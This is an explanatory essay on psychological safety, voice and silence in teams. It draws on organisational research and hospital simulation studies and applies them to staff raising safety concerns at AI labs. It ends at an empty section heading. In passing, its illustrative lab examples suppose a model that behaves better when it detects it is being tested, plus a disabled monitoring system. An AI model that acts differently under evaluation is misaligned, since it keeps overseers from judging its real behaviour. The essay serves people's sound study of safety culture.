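# Psychological safety and speaking up about safety concerns in AI research teams

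## What psychological safety and speaking up mean, and why AI labs are a test of them

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, admit mistakes and object to decisions without being punished or humiliated. Organisational researchers have studied the idea since the 1960s, and it is now a common explanation for why people keep quiet about problems they see at work. Much of the research on speaking up comes from hospitals and airline cockpits, where people can die if a doubt goes unspoken. Companies that build advanced AI systems face a similar difficulty, because the person who first notices that a model is unsafe, or that someone botched a safety test, often doesn't decide whether to release the model.

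A restaurant kitchen can illustrate four related terms. In a kitchen with psychological safety, a cook who has salted the stock twice says so, because everyone there expects the others to help rather than jeer. Voice means choosing to tell someone who could act about a problem, doubt or idea, as when a dishwasher suggests to the head chef that the plate rack should stand nearer the door. Speaking up is voice about a safety risk, usually directed at a peer or superior. A waiter speaks up when he stops the chef because a dish for a guest with a nut allergy contains almonds. Silence means knowingly withholding a problem, doubt or idea from someone who could act on it. The waiter is silent if he sees the almonds, says nothing and serves the dish, but not if he never noticed them.

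Speak-up climate is the shared belief among a unit's members about what will happen to people who speak up there. If the whole evening shift remembers that the last person to stop a plate had to scrub ovens for a week, it has a poor climate, even if the owner promises otherwise in the handbook. An authority gradient is a difference in status between two people that makes the junior one reluctant to challenge the senior one. An apprentice who would immediately tell another apprentice about the almonds may hesitate to tell a chef with thirty years' experience.

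Psychological safety is broader than speak-up climate because it covers asking for help and admitting mistakes as well as raising objections. A team may respond calmly when people admit mistakes and still treat anyone who questions the deadline badly.

### From therapy groups to work teams

*A History of Psychological Safety*, by the training firm Psych Safety, traces the phrase to a 1954 essay on creativity by the psychotherapist Carl Rogers. Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis brought it into the study of organisations with a 1965 book about T-groups, which were small, unstructured discussion groups with a trained facilitator. They argued that people learn new behaviour only when they feel safe enough to experiment and expose their uncertainty. *Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017), a statistical pooling of earlier studies, quotes Schein and Bennis's description of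 a setting that "encourages provisional tries and which tolerates failure without retaliation, renunciation, or guilt". At this stage the idea was about a person's readiness to change, not about reporting hazards.

William Kahn applied the idea of psychological safety to ordinary workplaces in 1990. He studied summer camp counsellors and members of an architecture firm to learn when people put themselves into their jobs and when they hold back. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Psychological Conditions of Personal Engagement and Disengagement at Work*, he concluded that people tacitly ask of each situation how meaningful it is to bring themselves in, how safe it is, and how much they have to give. Safety meant feeling able to show oneself "without fear of negative consequences to self-image, status, or career". The architecture firm was organised rather like a family, with a father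 figure at the head and a "favoured son" and a "bad son" who had very different freedom to speak. Kahn also saw people withdraw faster from conflict with a superior than with a peer, a pattern this literature later called the authority gradient. His ratings illustrate his model rather than test it, so the study provides a close description of two workplaces.

### Edmondson's 51 teams

Kahn described safety as something an individual feels, and Amy Edmondson redefined it as a property of teams. She had already studied medication errors in a hospital, where one nurse told her that you were never afraid to tell the nurse manager about an error because the drugs were too toxic, while a nurse on another team said, "You get put on trial!" In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, Edmondson (1999) examined whether such beliefs differ between teams in the same organisation and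 whether the difference affects their work.

She studied a maker of office furniture with about 5,000 employees. She first sat in on meetings of eight teams and interviewed 17 people, then turned what she heard into survey statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team". The resulting seven-item survey is still in use. She sent the survey to all 496 members of 53 teams, and 427 people from 51 teams replied. She also asked two or three managers who received each team's work to rate it, and 135 of 150 did. Last, she went back to observe and interview seven teams with very high or very low scores for what she called learning behaviour: seeking feedback, asking for help, talking about errors and trying things out.

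Teams that felt safer reported more learning behaviour. Psychological safety alone accounted for about 63% of the variation between teams in self-reported learning behaviour, and about a third when Edmondson used the outside managers' ratings instead. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because people who fill in both halves of a questionnaire at one sitting tend to give answers that agree with each other. It is still large for a study of this kind.

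Teams with more learning behaviour also performed better, as judged by the outside managers. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behaviour, psychological safety made no further detectable difference to performance. She interpreted this to mean that safety makes people more willing to ask questions and admit errors, which in turn improves the work. She had also expected a team's confidence in its own competence to matter, because people would reveal an error only if they thought the team could do something useful with the news. Once she controlled for psychological safety, confidence did not help predict the teams' own reports of learning, but it did help predict the outside managers' ratings.

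"Team-level" has a precise meaning in this work. It requires that members of one team answer more like each other than like members of other teams. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between teams and W is the variance among members within a team. A value of 0 would mean that knowing a person's team tells you nothing about the answer. Edmondson got 0.39 for psychological safety, against 0.03 for how motivated people felt by the work itself, which is a personal matter. So the belief does belong to teams in good part. It also follows that more than half the variation lay between members of the same team, who by no means all saw it alike.

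The firm had three publications teams with the same general task and, in the view of outside managers, similar resources. One scored 3.9 for psychological safety and the others 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the low-scoring team complained that its leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well". An average across the firm would have hidden that team's low score, and judging an AI lab by its company-wide staff survey carries the same risk.

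Another case from the interviews is closer to what one would fear in a lab. Members of a product development team thought their assignment served the firm's internal needs rather than its customers. Some preferred to carry it out without question because, a colleague said, they worried about "getting their hands slapped". Meanwhile, the team kept pursuing approaches that led nowhere.

All this evidence comes from one company, and the surveys were taken at about the same time, so the direction of cause is unclear. Teams may come to feel safe because they perform well. Edmondson conceded that her data could not conclusively separate psychological safety from related ideas, especially trust, and later critics have pressed the point. She also did not measure warnings of danger specifically. Learning behaviour includes asking a customer for an opinion, which takes less courage than telling a director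 to stop.

### What psychological safety is not

Trust is the concept closest to psychological safety. Frazier and colleagues repeat Edmondson's 2004 distinction that trust is your willingness to give others the benefit of the doubt, while psychological safety is your belief that they will give it to you. For example, an engineer can trust a colleague's code entirely and still expect him to sneer at her question about it.

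Niceness can work against psychological safety. In 1999 Edmondson distinguished her concept from group cohesion because close-knit groups can become less willing to disagree. *What People Get Wrong About Psychological Safety* (Edmondson and Kerrissey, 2025) calls niceness "the easy way out of a difficult conversation". According to Psych Safety's notes on the piece, its example is President Kennedy. His advisers kept their doubts to themselves before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and he then set up a process that forced candour in time for the Cuban missile crisis. People in a safe team may find the argument very uncomfortable, and they may lose it, since a leader who hears out an objection is free to decide against it.

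Psychological safety is also separate from how high a team's standards are. Edmondson and Kerrissey treat psychological safety and accountability as independent dimensions, and they grant that a team can feel very safe and still do poor work. Never punishing carelessness does not in itself make it easier for people at a lab to object to a launch.

Job security is where the boundary gets awkward. The same two authors write that psychological safety "doesn't mean freedom from layoffs". Fair enough, if the layoffs follow a budget cut. But Kahn's definition includes consequences for one's career, and Edmondson's 1999 paper counts lost promotions, raises and project assignments among the costs that keep people quiet. Dismissal for having spoken therefore falls inside the concept, and dismissal for other reasons falls outside it. Staff cannot always tell which they are looking at. Psych Safety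 has since challenged the slogan that psychological safety is not job security, on the strength of a study of its own, while agreeing that the two are distinct. (Both sides have a stake here: the firm sells training, and Edmondson and Kerrissey disclose paid consulting for companies that they discuss.)

An employer also cannot create psychological safety by decree. The Rhode Island state senate passed a Workplace Psychological Safety Act in 2024. *Debunking misconceptions about workplace psychological safety*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, quotes two authors' comment on the act that ordering people to have psychological safety "or else" will not produce it. A written speak-up policy is evidence of what a company has promised, but finding out what its staff believe requires asking them.

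### Five steps from a problem to a remedy

Even on a team that feels safe, a problem gets fixed only if someone notices it, judges it worth raising, speaks up, and is heard by a person who can act, and action follows. Psychological safety most directly affects whether people speak up. The table below gives each step an illustrative probability to show the arithmetic. Nobody has measured these figures.

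| Step | Chance | Problems left, out of 1,000 | Problems left if the chance of speaking is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.8 | 800 | 800 |
| Judges it worth raising | 0.5 | 400 | 400 |
| Speaks | 0.6 | 240 | 360 |
| Is heard | 0.7 | 168 | 252 |
| Action follows | 0.5 | 84 | 126 |

About 8% of problems are remedied. Raising the chance that someone with a concern speaks up from 0.6 to 0.9, which would be a remarkable success for any training programme, increases this to only about 13%. Even if everyone with a concern voiced it, only 14% of problems would be remedied, because people do not see half the problems they notice as worth raising, and half of the concerns that get a hearing lead to nothing.

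The arithmetic assumes that changing one step leaves the others unchanged. In practice the steps probably affect each other, which could raise or lower the result. If managers who welcome objections also listen better and act more often, raising those probabilities from 0.7 and 0.5 to, say, 0.8 and 0.6, the 13% becomes about 17%. If the extra reports overwhelm the people who receive them and the chance of being heard drops to 0.5, the result is 9% and the gain almost vanishes. Staff who see nothing happen after a warning also have less reason to give the next one. The belief that speaking up will change nothing is called futility, and it differs from fear of punishment.

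### Who would have to speak in an AI lab

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its time, and people in many roles work on it. Researchers devise the training methods and run experiments. Engineers build the data pipelines, keep the computing clusters running and put the model into products. Evaluators test what it can do, including harmful tasks such as helping with a cyberattack. Safety staff design safeguards and judge whether the test results are good enough for release. Launch managers manage the schedule, and executives decide what to build and when to ship. Any of them might have a safety concern. An evaluator might find that test questions leaked into the training data, which invalidates the scores. An engineer might notice that a colleague switched off a monitoring system during a long run and forgot to turn it back on. A researcher might suspect that the model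 behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. A member of the safety staff might think that a threshold was changed after the results came in, and a launch manager might see the time for testing shrink from weeks to days.

The leaked questions and the dead monitor are concrete errors, which a colleague can check the same day. The researcher's suspicion is a speculative risk concern, a worry about harm that has not happened and that nobody can yet demonstrate. The waiter with the almonds only had to point at the plate, but the researcher has to persuade people to delay something expensive on the strength of an argument. She also has to do it under launch pressure, the push from deadlines, rivals and revenue to release on schedule. She may doubt that she has a concern at all before she is ever afraid to voice it. That doubt belongs to the second step of the table, where her team's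 psychological safety may help her less.

Edmondson studied what people would say within their own team, but in a lab the evaluator and the executive who can stop a release are on different teams, with several people between them. If a warning must pass through three of those people and each passes it on faithfully eight times in ten (again an invented figure), only about half the warnings will reach the executive. This could happen even if every evaluator felt safe speaking up within their own team.

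## Finding out why staff speak or stay silent

Silence is hard to study because it leaves no record. A hospital can count the errors its nurses report, but not the ones they keep to themselves. Researchers therefore mostly ask people, using questionnaires about how safe they feel and how often they speak up, or interviews about a time when they held something back. Fewer run experiments. These studies have found several reasons for silence, and a remedy for one can fail to help with another.

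### How much psychological safety explains

Frazier and colleagues pooled 136 samples, covering more than 22,000 people and nearly 5,000 groups, to study what correlates with psychological safety. Eight of those samples, totaling 4,758 people, included a measure of voice, or speaking up. The average correlation between psychological safety and voice was 0.27, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

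Questionnaires are imperfect instruments, and random noise in the answers pulls a correlation towards 0. The team therefore also estimated what they would have found with perfect questionnaires, using

ρ = r / √(a × b),

where r is the observed correlation and a and b are the reliabilities of the two questionnaires, meaning how well the items within each one agree. This raised the figure to 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.35. Working backwards, 0.27 divided by 0.31 is about 0.87, so the questionnaires were fairly reliable and the correction made little difference.

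Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For 0.3 that is 0.09, or 9%, which leaves 91% of the differences in how much people speak to go with something else. That sounds like next to nothing, but imagine 200 staff, half of whom feel safe, and suppose that half of the 200 speak up about problems. With a correlation of 0.3, 65 of the 100 who feel safe speak up, against 35 of the 100 who don't. (When both splits are even, the rule is 50 plus or minus half the correlation in percentage points.)

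The 65-to-35 comparison slightly overstates the result because it treats psychological safety and speaking up as yes-or-no matters. Both vary by degree, and splitting two continuous scales at their medians gives about 60 to 40 for the same correlation. Either way, many people speak up without feeling safe, and many feel safe but stay silent. A lab that only raises its psychological safety scores should expect a real but limited gain.

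In the same data, psychological safety was linked more closely to learning behaviour (corrected correlation 0.62) and information sharing (0.52) than to voice. The link to voice is probably weaker because speaking up is harder, since a suggestion usually implies that somebody's current way of working is wrong. Even so, "voice" in this research mostly means suggesting improvements rather than warning of danger. For citizenship behaviour, the group of helpful acts beyond formal duties that includes voice, the correlation was also lower in unpublished studies (0.26) than in published ones (0.35).

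Psychological safety is more closely related to leadership, peer support and role clarity than to personality. Its corrected correlation was 0.17 with emotional stability, 0.35 with a proactive temperament and 0.03 with openness to new experience, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The correlation was 0.44 for good relations with one's leader, 0.62 for support from peers and 0.63 for clarity about one's own role. Role clarity deserves attention in a lab, where it may be quite unclear whose job it is to say that a test was too short. The corrected correlation of 0.86 with interdependence, the degree to which people need each other to get their work done, looks too high. It came from five samples, and at that level the two questionnaires would be measuring almost the same thing. The corresponding figure for whole groups was only 0.40.

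*A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* (Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, 2017) sorts the predictors of voice, or speaking up, into five families and identifies the strongest in each: personal initiative among dispositions, felt responsibility among attitudes to the job, engagement among emotions and beliefs, the quality of the relationship with one's supervisor among leaders' behaviours, and a positive workplace climate among features of the setting. Felt responsibility is easy to overlook when discussion focuses on courage. An engineer who notices that a monitoring system is off may be unafraid to speak up and still say nothing, because monitoring belongs to another team.

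### Fear and futility

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports the best-known interviews on silence. The researchers spoke to 40 full-time employees from fields such as consulting, financial services and advertising, recruited from part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. According to Psych Safety's summary, 34 of the 40 recalled at least one important issue that they hadn't felt free to raise, and no more than about half described themselves as generally at ease with speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or supervisor, which 37.5% mentioned.

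A sample of forty ambitious MBA students can't show how common silence is in the working population. But the students are a reasonable match for the staff of an AI company, since they are educated, mobile and employed for what they know. It is also worrying that competence tops the list, because many safety concerns are partly about somebody's competence. It is hard to say "the evaluation is flawed" without implying that whoever built it made a mistake.

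Milliken and colleagues report that the reason people gave most often for staying silent was fear of being seen or labelled negatively, and so damaging relationships they valued. This is milder than fear of being fired, since a person can be sure of keeping their job and still dread becoming known as the one who always objects. The belief that speaking up would be futile ranked third, according to a *Harvard Business Review* excerpt that NYU Stern reproduced in 2015.

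A later study complicates the conclusion these interviews suggest, that fear is the main problem and futility a lesser one. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) examines whether voice and silence are opposites. On a single issue they must be, because you either raise it or you don't. Over a month, though, a person meets many issues and can raise a lot of them while staying silent about a few others. Across earlier studies the corrected correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, so how much someone speaks up accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much they hold back.

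An evaluator might file six suggestions about the testing software in a month but tell no one that a colleague moved the pass mark on a dangerous-capability test after the results came in. She would score high on both voice and silence. A lab that counted only the concerns it received would rate her highly because it would not see the one she withheld.

Sherf and colleagues explain the split between voice and silence with an idea from motivation research, that people have one system for pursuing what they want and another for avoiding harm. Voice comes mainly from the first system, so it should depend on perceived impact, the sense that speaking can change something. Silence comes from the second, so it should depend on psychological safety. Their pooled data fitted these predictions. According to Psych Safety's summary, the data came from 162 papers, with over 50,000 respondents on voice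 and roughly 12,500 on silence. The figures below are shares of the variation that the analysis could predict.

| | Share due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | 67% | 28% |
| Silence | 11% | 85% |

These are shares of only the differences in silence that the two factors predict. If the factors together predicted 20% of all the differences in silence (an invented figure), psychological safety would account for 17 percentage points, and 80 points would remain unexplained.

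The researchers then followed a group of employees for six months, and the pattern held from month to month. Earlier safety and impact predicted later silence and voice, but not the other way around. This is better evidence about the direction of cause than a single survey can give, though another factor, such as a change of manager, could still affect all four. The result also seems to conflict with the common-sense idea that people learn futility by speaking up and getting nowhere. One possible explanation is that people learn futility from how others respond, while the study counted only how much people spoke.

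The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Milliken and colleagues asked people why they had kept quiet, and people who look back on a silence mostly remember fear. If they had asked the same 40 people what had moved them to speak on other occasions, they might have heard much more about whether anyone would listen. In a lab, then, protecting staff from retaliation should mainly reduce what they hide, and showing them that warnings change decisions should mainly increase what they volunteer. A lab needs both, but most advice on psychological safety covers only the first.

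A manager can try to tell fear from resignation by asking two questions: "Would you raise this if nobody could find out it came from you?" and "Would you raise it if you knew the person would act on it?" A frightened employee is likely to say yes to the first, while a resigned one is likely to be indifferent to the first and say yes to the second. Nobody has validated these questions as a test, but they take little effort to ask.

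Not all silence comes from fear or a sense of futility. Michael Parke, who co-wrote the 2021 study, has since reported that some high performers deliberately hold information back until the right moment, and that managers often reward them for it (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Strategic Silence Helps Employees*). In most offices this is simply tactful or politically sensible, but it is riskier before a launch, because the moment they are waiting for may come after the decision.

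### Rules people carry with them

Staff often stay silent without weighing the consequences, although explanations based on fear and futility suggest that they do. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, argue that people hold taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate, and apply them without thinking. The first of their four studies, which used interviews in a large corporation, suggested that such beliefs made people reluctant to voice even suggestions that would plainly help the company. The second used a survey to check whether the beliefs were more widespread.

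One of these beliefs is that the boss will take criticism personally because he or she feels ownership of the thing criticised. Another, listed in Leaderonomics' *Self-Censorship*, is that one needs solid data or a solution before saying anything. Both are sometimes sensible, which is presumably why people hold them. Managers do get attached to their projects and tire of half-formed complaints.

The belief that one needs solid data before speaking up does particular harm in an AI lab because it lets staff report concrete errors but keeps them from raising speculative risks. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves better when it is being tested has only a pattern in some transcripts. To get solid data, she needs two weeks and a share of the computing cluster, but she can't ask her manager for them without raising the concern she believes she may not raise yet. So she waits for proof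 she has no way to collect, and the team never discusses how much evidence a concern should need before it gets a hearing.

The belief about ownership has the strongest effect in small groups. If four people built a company's main test for dangerous capabilities, at least one of them will probably be in any meeting about its results, and may be running the meeting. Everyone else there knows whose work they would be questioning if they raised a doubt.

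These beliefs can also make an open-door policy fail even when the manager means it, because the employee never considers whether this manager is different. Glassenberg's Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012), describes the beliefs as internalised from employees' dealings with authority over time. If so, a new hire arrives with rules learned from earlier bosses, teachers and perhaps a thesis supervisor, and starts revising them based on the first few weeks.

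Newcomers are worth watching because they notice things that established staff have stopped seeing and have not yet learned which subjects are sensitive. They may ask blunt questions for a while, until a colleague reacts impatiently to one. A lab that has doubled its headcount in a year could compare its psychological safety scores by length of service as well as by team.

Detert doubts that managers can dislodge such beliefs, according to Business Psychology, a website that summarised the research for practitioners. Its advice is to discuss the beliefs openly, tell staff which ones do not apply on their team, and reward people who speak up. "You can tell me about a worry before you can prove it" is more useful than "my door is always open" because it contradicts a rule the listener is following.

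### Feeling powerless

Rank is another obstacle to speaking up. Elizabeth Morrison and Kelly See of NYU Stern, with Caitlin Pan of SIM University, ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. According to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* (2014), all three studies pointed to a feeling of powerlessness as one of the root causes of silence. It mattered how much power people believed they had relative to others at work.

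The result is more persuasive because surveys and an experiment agree. Surveys alone would leave open whether feeling powerless makes people stay silent or staying silent makes them feel powerless. An experiment can help settle this, although what a volunteer withholds in a laboratory is trivial compared with a warning that delays a product.

Powerlessness probably works through both causes already described. A junior person has more to fear from a superior and less hope of changing the superior's mind. Because the feeling is relative, it can affect people whom outsiders would call powerful. A senior safety researcher with a doctorate and a large salary may feel powerless in a room with the chief executive and three vice-presidents, and may in fact have little power there.

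Staff are supposed to bring concerns to their supervisors, but supervisors may also doubt that their organisation welcomes openness. In an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, cited in NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, only 29% of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. According to UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice*, managers who lack the authority to act on ideas also tend to stop asking for them, because asking creates an expectation that they cannot meet.

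### When everybody already knows

In *The Voice Bystander Effect* (2019), Hussain, Shu, Tangirala and Ekkirala argued that employees are less likely to speak up about a problem when several of them know about it. A problem that ten people have noticed is therefore not necessarily safer than one that a single person has noticed, even though any of the ten could report it. The effect's name comes from the older observation that a person in trouble may get less help from a crowd than from a single passer-by, because each witness assumes that somebody else is dealing with it.

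A small piece of game theory, known as the volunteer's dilemma, shows that this can happen even among people who reason carefully. Suppose that an unreported problem costs everyone who knows of it an amount b, and that reporting it costs the reporter c, which is smaller than b. Someone who is the only one to know will report it, because c is less than b. Now let n people know, and suppose that each stays silent with probability q. Speaking costs a person c for certain. Staying silent costs b, but only if none of the other n − 1 people speaks, which has probability q^(n−1). The situation settles where the two options are equally attractive:

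c = b × q^(n−1), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that nobody speaks is then q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The results below assume that the burden of reporting is a quarter of the harm from the problem.

| People who know | Chance that each stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 18% |
| 10 | 86% | 21% |

In the model, more witnesses make a report less likely, even though nobody is cowardly or confused. Real colleagues don't calculate like this, and unlike the people in the model, they can talk to each other. But talking doesn't always help. A group that has complained about a problem over lunch for three weeks may feel that they have aired it thoroughly, even though nobody who could fix it was there.

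In the model, reducing what a person loses by reporting from a quarter of b to a twentieth cuts the chance that all five people stay silent from 18% to about 2%. Giving one named person the duty to report returns the group to the first row of the table. Both changes matter in a lab because many people can often see the same problem. For example, everyone in the launch channel can see that the time for testing has shrunk from three weeks to four days.

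### What speaking costs the speaker

People also watch what happens to colleagues who speak, and the content of the message matters. Researchers separate promotive voice, which offers suggestions for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which warns of something harmful. Chamberlin and colleagues found that people who made more suggestions tended to have better job performance, while people who gave more warnings tended to have worse performance.

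Staff who raise problems tend to do less well than those who raise ideas, and there are at least two possible explanations. Supervisors, who often supply the performance ratings in this research, may mark down people who bring bad news. Or people who are struggling or unhappy may see more to warn about. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. An employee deciding whether to speak up can't tell either, and she may conclude from what she sees that raising problems would hurt her career, whether or not that's true.

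Warning about a problem also raises the speaker's anxiety in the moment, while making a suggestion raises their pride, according to Psych Safety's notes on a 2023 review by Morrison. Milliken and colleagues had already described a slower effect, that the social consequences of speaking up can take away a person's ability to influence anything. This links the fear of speaking up to the belief that it is useless. If someone warns twice, gets a reputation for gloom, and is no longer asked for her opinion, that belief has become accurate.

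People who give warnings also differ in temperament from those who make suggestions. Kakkar, Tangirala and colleagues (2016), in *Dispositional Antecedents of Promotive and Prohibitive Voice*, surveyed 291 employees and their managers. Employees strongly inclined to pursue gains made more suggestions and gave fewer warnings, while those inclined to avoid harm gave more warnings. Sherf and colleagues instead treat warning as a form of pursuit, in which someone accepts a personal risk to protect the group. Both can be true, since a cautious person may be quicker to see the harm but still need some sense of impact to raise it with a manager. A company that recruits for optimism and drive, as young technology companies do, may be hiring fewer of the people who would warn it.

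SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, describes speaking up as iterative, meaning that what happens after an employee first raises a concern affects whether they raise another. A lab therefore learns little from knowing that an employee once raised a concern, and would do better to ask whether the same employee has raised another since.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

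Several of the remedies below come from advice that Research Square and UNC Executive Development give managers, based on the work of Sherf and colleagues. The rest follow from the causes. The evidence that each cause exists is stronger than the evidence that its remedy works. The quotations below are invented.

| Why the person is silent | What one might hear in a lab | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of punishment or a bad reputation | "I don't want to be the one who held up the launch." | Shield the speaker from backlash, and offer several routes: private meetings, anonymous surveys, a meeting with the manager's own manager |
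| Futility | "They'll ship it anyway." | Report back on every concern, with the reason whenever the answer is no, and let staff see some decisions change |
| Belief that one needs solid data | "I can't prove it yet." | Say outright that an unproven worry is welcome, and provide time and computing power to check it |
| Belief that the boss will take it personally | "That benchmark is her baby." | Let someone other than its author receive criticism of a piece of work |
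| Feeling powerless | "Nobody at that meeting knows who I am." | Ask junior staff for their view directly, before senior people have given theirs |
| Assuming that others will report it | "Somebody must have flagged that already." | Give one named person the duty to report, and make reporting quick |
| Not seeing it as one's job | "Monitoring isn't our team." | Write down who should raise which problems, and with whom |
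| Waiting for a better moment | "I'll mention it after the review." | Collect concerns by a fixed date ahead of the decision |

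## Recognising silence: what observers saw in operating rooms and wards

In interviews, people can report only the silences they remember and are willing to admit. Some researchers have therefore watched staff at work, and others have had a senior doctor make mistakes on purpose and recorded what everyone else did. Hospitals suit this kind of study because many medical mistakes are clear-cut. If a doctor orders twice the safe dose of a drug, an observer knows that somebody should object and can note whether anyone does.

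### Ninety hours in the operating room

For *Communication failures in the operating room* (Lingard, Espin and colleagues, 2004), three trained observers spent 90 hours watching 94 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and trainees during 48 operations. They took notes on every exchange about the operation, whether in words or gestures. The researchers classed 129 of the 421 exchanges (30.6%) as communication failures, or about one every 42 minutes.

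They borrowed their coding scheme from rhetoric and examined the timing, content, purpose and audience of each exchange. They counted an exchange as a failure if any of the four was flawed. Some failures had more than one flaw, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Flaw | Failures with this flaw | Example from the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: the exchange came too late | 59 (46%) | A surgeon asks whether the patient has had antibiotics more than an hour into the operation. They work best within 30 minutes of the first cut. |
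| Content: information was missing or wrong | 46 (36%) | Asked about an intensive care bed, a surgeon replies that the patient probably won't need one and that there probably isn't one anyway. |
| Purpose: the exchange settled nothing, or had an unsuitable aim | 31 (24%) | Nurses wonder whether the basin for a donated liver needs ice. Neither knows, and the conversation stops. |
| Audience: a key person was absent | 27 (21%) | Nurses and an anaesthetist decide how to position the patient without a surgeon. |

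These figures describe failed communication, and the rate of silence could be higher or lower. Observers can't record a remark that nobody made. If a nurse had realised after ten minutes that the patient had no antibiotics and kept it to herself, the notes would contain nothing about it until the surgeon asked. The notes also don't show why a question came late, and the surgeon may have forgotten to ask earlier.

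The observations do show how people can voice a doubt without getting it resolved. The nurses with the basin asked their question aloud, but nobody took it to a person who knew the answer. If someone had later asked the nurses whether they had raised the matter, they could honestly have said yes.

Only 47 of the 129 failures (36%) had an effect that the observers could see, usually wasted effort, tension or delay. One led to a procedural error, when a senior surgeon questioned a trainee anaesthetist about an intravenous line too late and the senior anaesthetist who had decided on the line wasn't there. Lingard and colleagues conclude that about a third of the failures jeopardised patient safety. This assumes that distraction and tension are themselves dangerous, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. However, the observers could count only immediate effects, so they would have missed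 an infection that appeared a week later.

*Deconstructing intraoperative communication failures* covers fewer operations in more detail. Its researchers filmed 22 hours of six complex operations and again found frequent failures. The failure rate in discussions that concerned hospital policy, or that policy required, worried them enough to call for more careful design of such procedures. Requiring a conversation evidently doesn't guarantee that people exchange useful information.

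### When the senior doctor errs on purpose

Researchers who stage a mistake know exactly when somebody ought to speak, which Lingard's observers did not. In the German simulation study *Do Residents and Nurses Communicate Safety Relevant Concerns?*, 59 physicians and 18 nursing staff helped to anaesthetise a simulated patient and quickly secure the airway. They knew the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. On the researchers' instructions, the attending created seven critical situations by ignoring national recommendations and hospital procedures and by ordering two potentially fatal drugs.

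Participants recognised 66% of the situations that called for someone to speak, but challenged the attending in only 28%. Out of 100 such situations, that works out to about 10 oblique challenges, 7 that raised the problem and then dropped it, and 11 that stated the concern clearly and pressed it. When participants could put things right without talking, 65% did so and said nothing.

Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants why they had held back. In 37% of cases they had no answer. In 35% they had noticed that the plan conflicted with what they knew and had decided not to mention it, which describes the silence more than it explains it. They cited the attending's authority in only 12% of cases, and in 8% they said that attendings broke the procedures every day. The large share with no answer fits Detert and Edmondson's claim that people apply rules about speaking without thinking,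 though some participants may not have wanted to admit fear in a debriefing. The researchers blame the authority gradient, but every mistake came from the attending, so nobody can tell how often the same people would have corrected a peer.

Students did better in a different simulation, even though it set a stricter standard for speaking up. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) had trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics assist an actor playing a senior physician, who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube while the patient, a mannequin, got into danger. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling him to stop, and not questions or suggestions, which a superior can easily dismiss. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, an article mainly about an older obedience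 study, 38 of the 59 students (64%) challenged him directly.

Several things could explain the gap between 28% and 64%. The students had practised speaking up in class about two weeks earlier, the doctor was a stranger, and they faced one worsening emergency instead of seven separate lapses. They may also have found the danger more obvious. Students challenged the doctor more often in sessions where an actor played a distraught relative who questioned the student and the doctor. The researchers had expected this distraction to reduce challenges.

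Simply Psychology also describes a 2020 simulation by Delaloye and colleagues in which a senior physician gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 of the teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members raised few challenges and when the physician behaved more hierarchically. Having several trained people in the room was not enough to prevent the error.

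A person may also have to object more than once. In *A multi institution longitudinal randomised control trial of speaking up*, which tests training, the scripted anaesthetist ignores the participant's challenge and carries on. A colleague who asks "are you sure?" and stops at "yes" has spoken up, but the patient in this scenario is still in danger.

### What a simulation cannot show

Everyone in a simulation knows that the patient can't die, so silence has less serious consequences than on a ward. Speaking up is also easier, because an objection delays no real operation and embarrasses nobody for long. Participants may even assume that an odd order is part of the exercise. So it's hard to say whether simulations overstate or understate silence. None of the German participants thought that the setting had changed their behaviour, but simulations are supposed to improve on such self-reports.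 *Maybe I’m not that approachable*, which used a simulation to prompt interviews with team leaders, acknowledges that its method can't establish how closely people's actions in the simulation match their practice.

The percentages also depend on how many mistakes the researchers script for the senior doctor and how obvious those mistakes are, so neither 28% nor 64% is the rate at which hospital staff speak up. The studies do show that trained people sometimes see a danger and say nothing, and a lab should take that possibility seriously even when its staff are experts.

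It is also unclear how much patients would gain from each extra challenge. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014), in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*, reviewed 26 studies and found only a few that directly linked speaking up with safety outcomes. In one, nurses' speaking up accounted for 18% of the variation in teams' technical performance, but a link at least that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six even if there were none (p = 0.17).

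The biggest limitation in applying these simulations to AI labs is that every staged mistake has a known right answer, which the researchers need to score the response. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability has nothing like a drug label to check. Okuyama and colleagues found that how clear a situation is affects whether staff decide to speak, so people probably stay silent about speculative risks more often than these simulations suggest.

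### Two telephone orders

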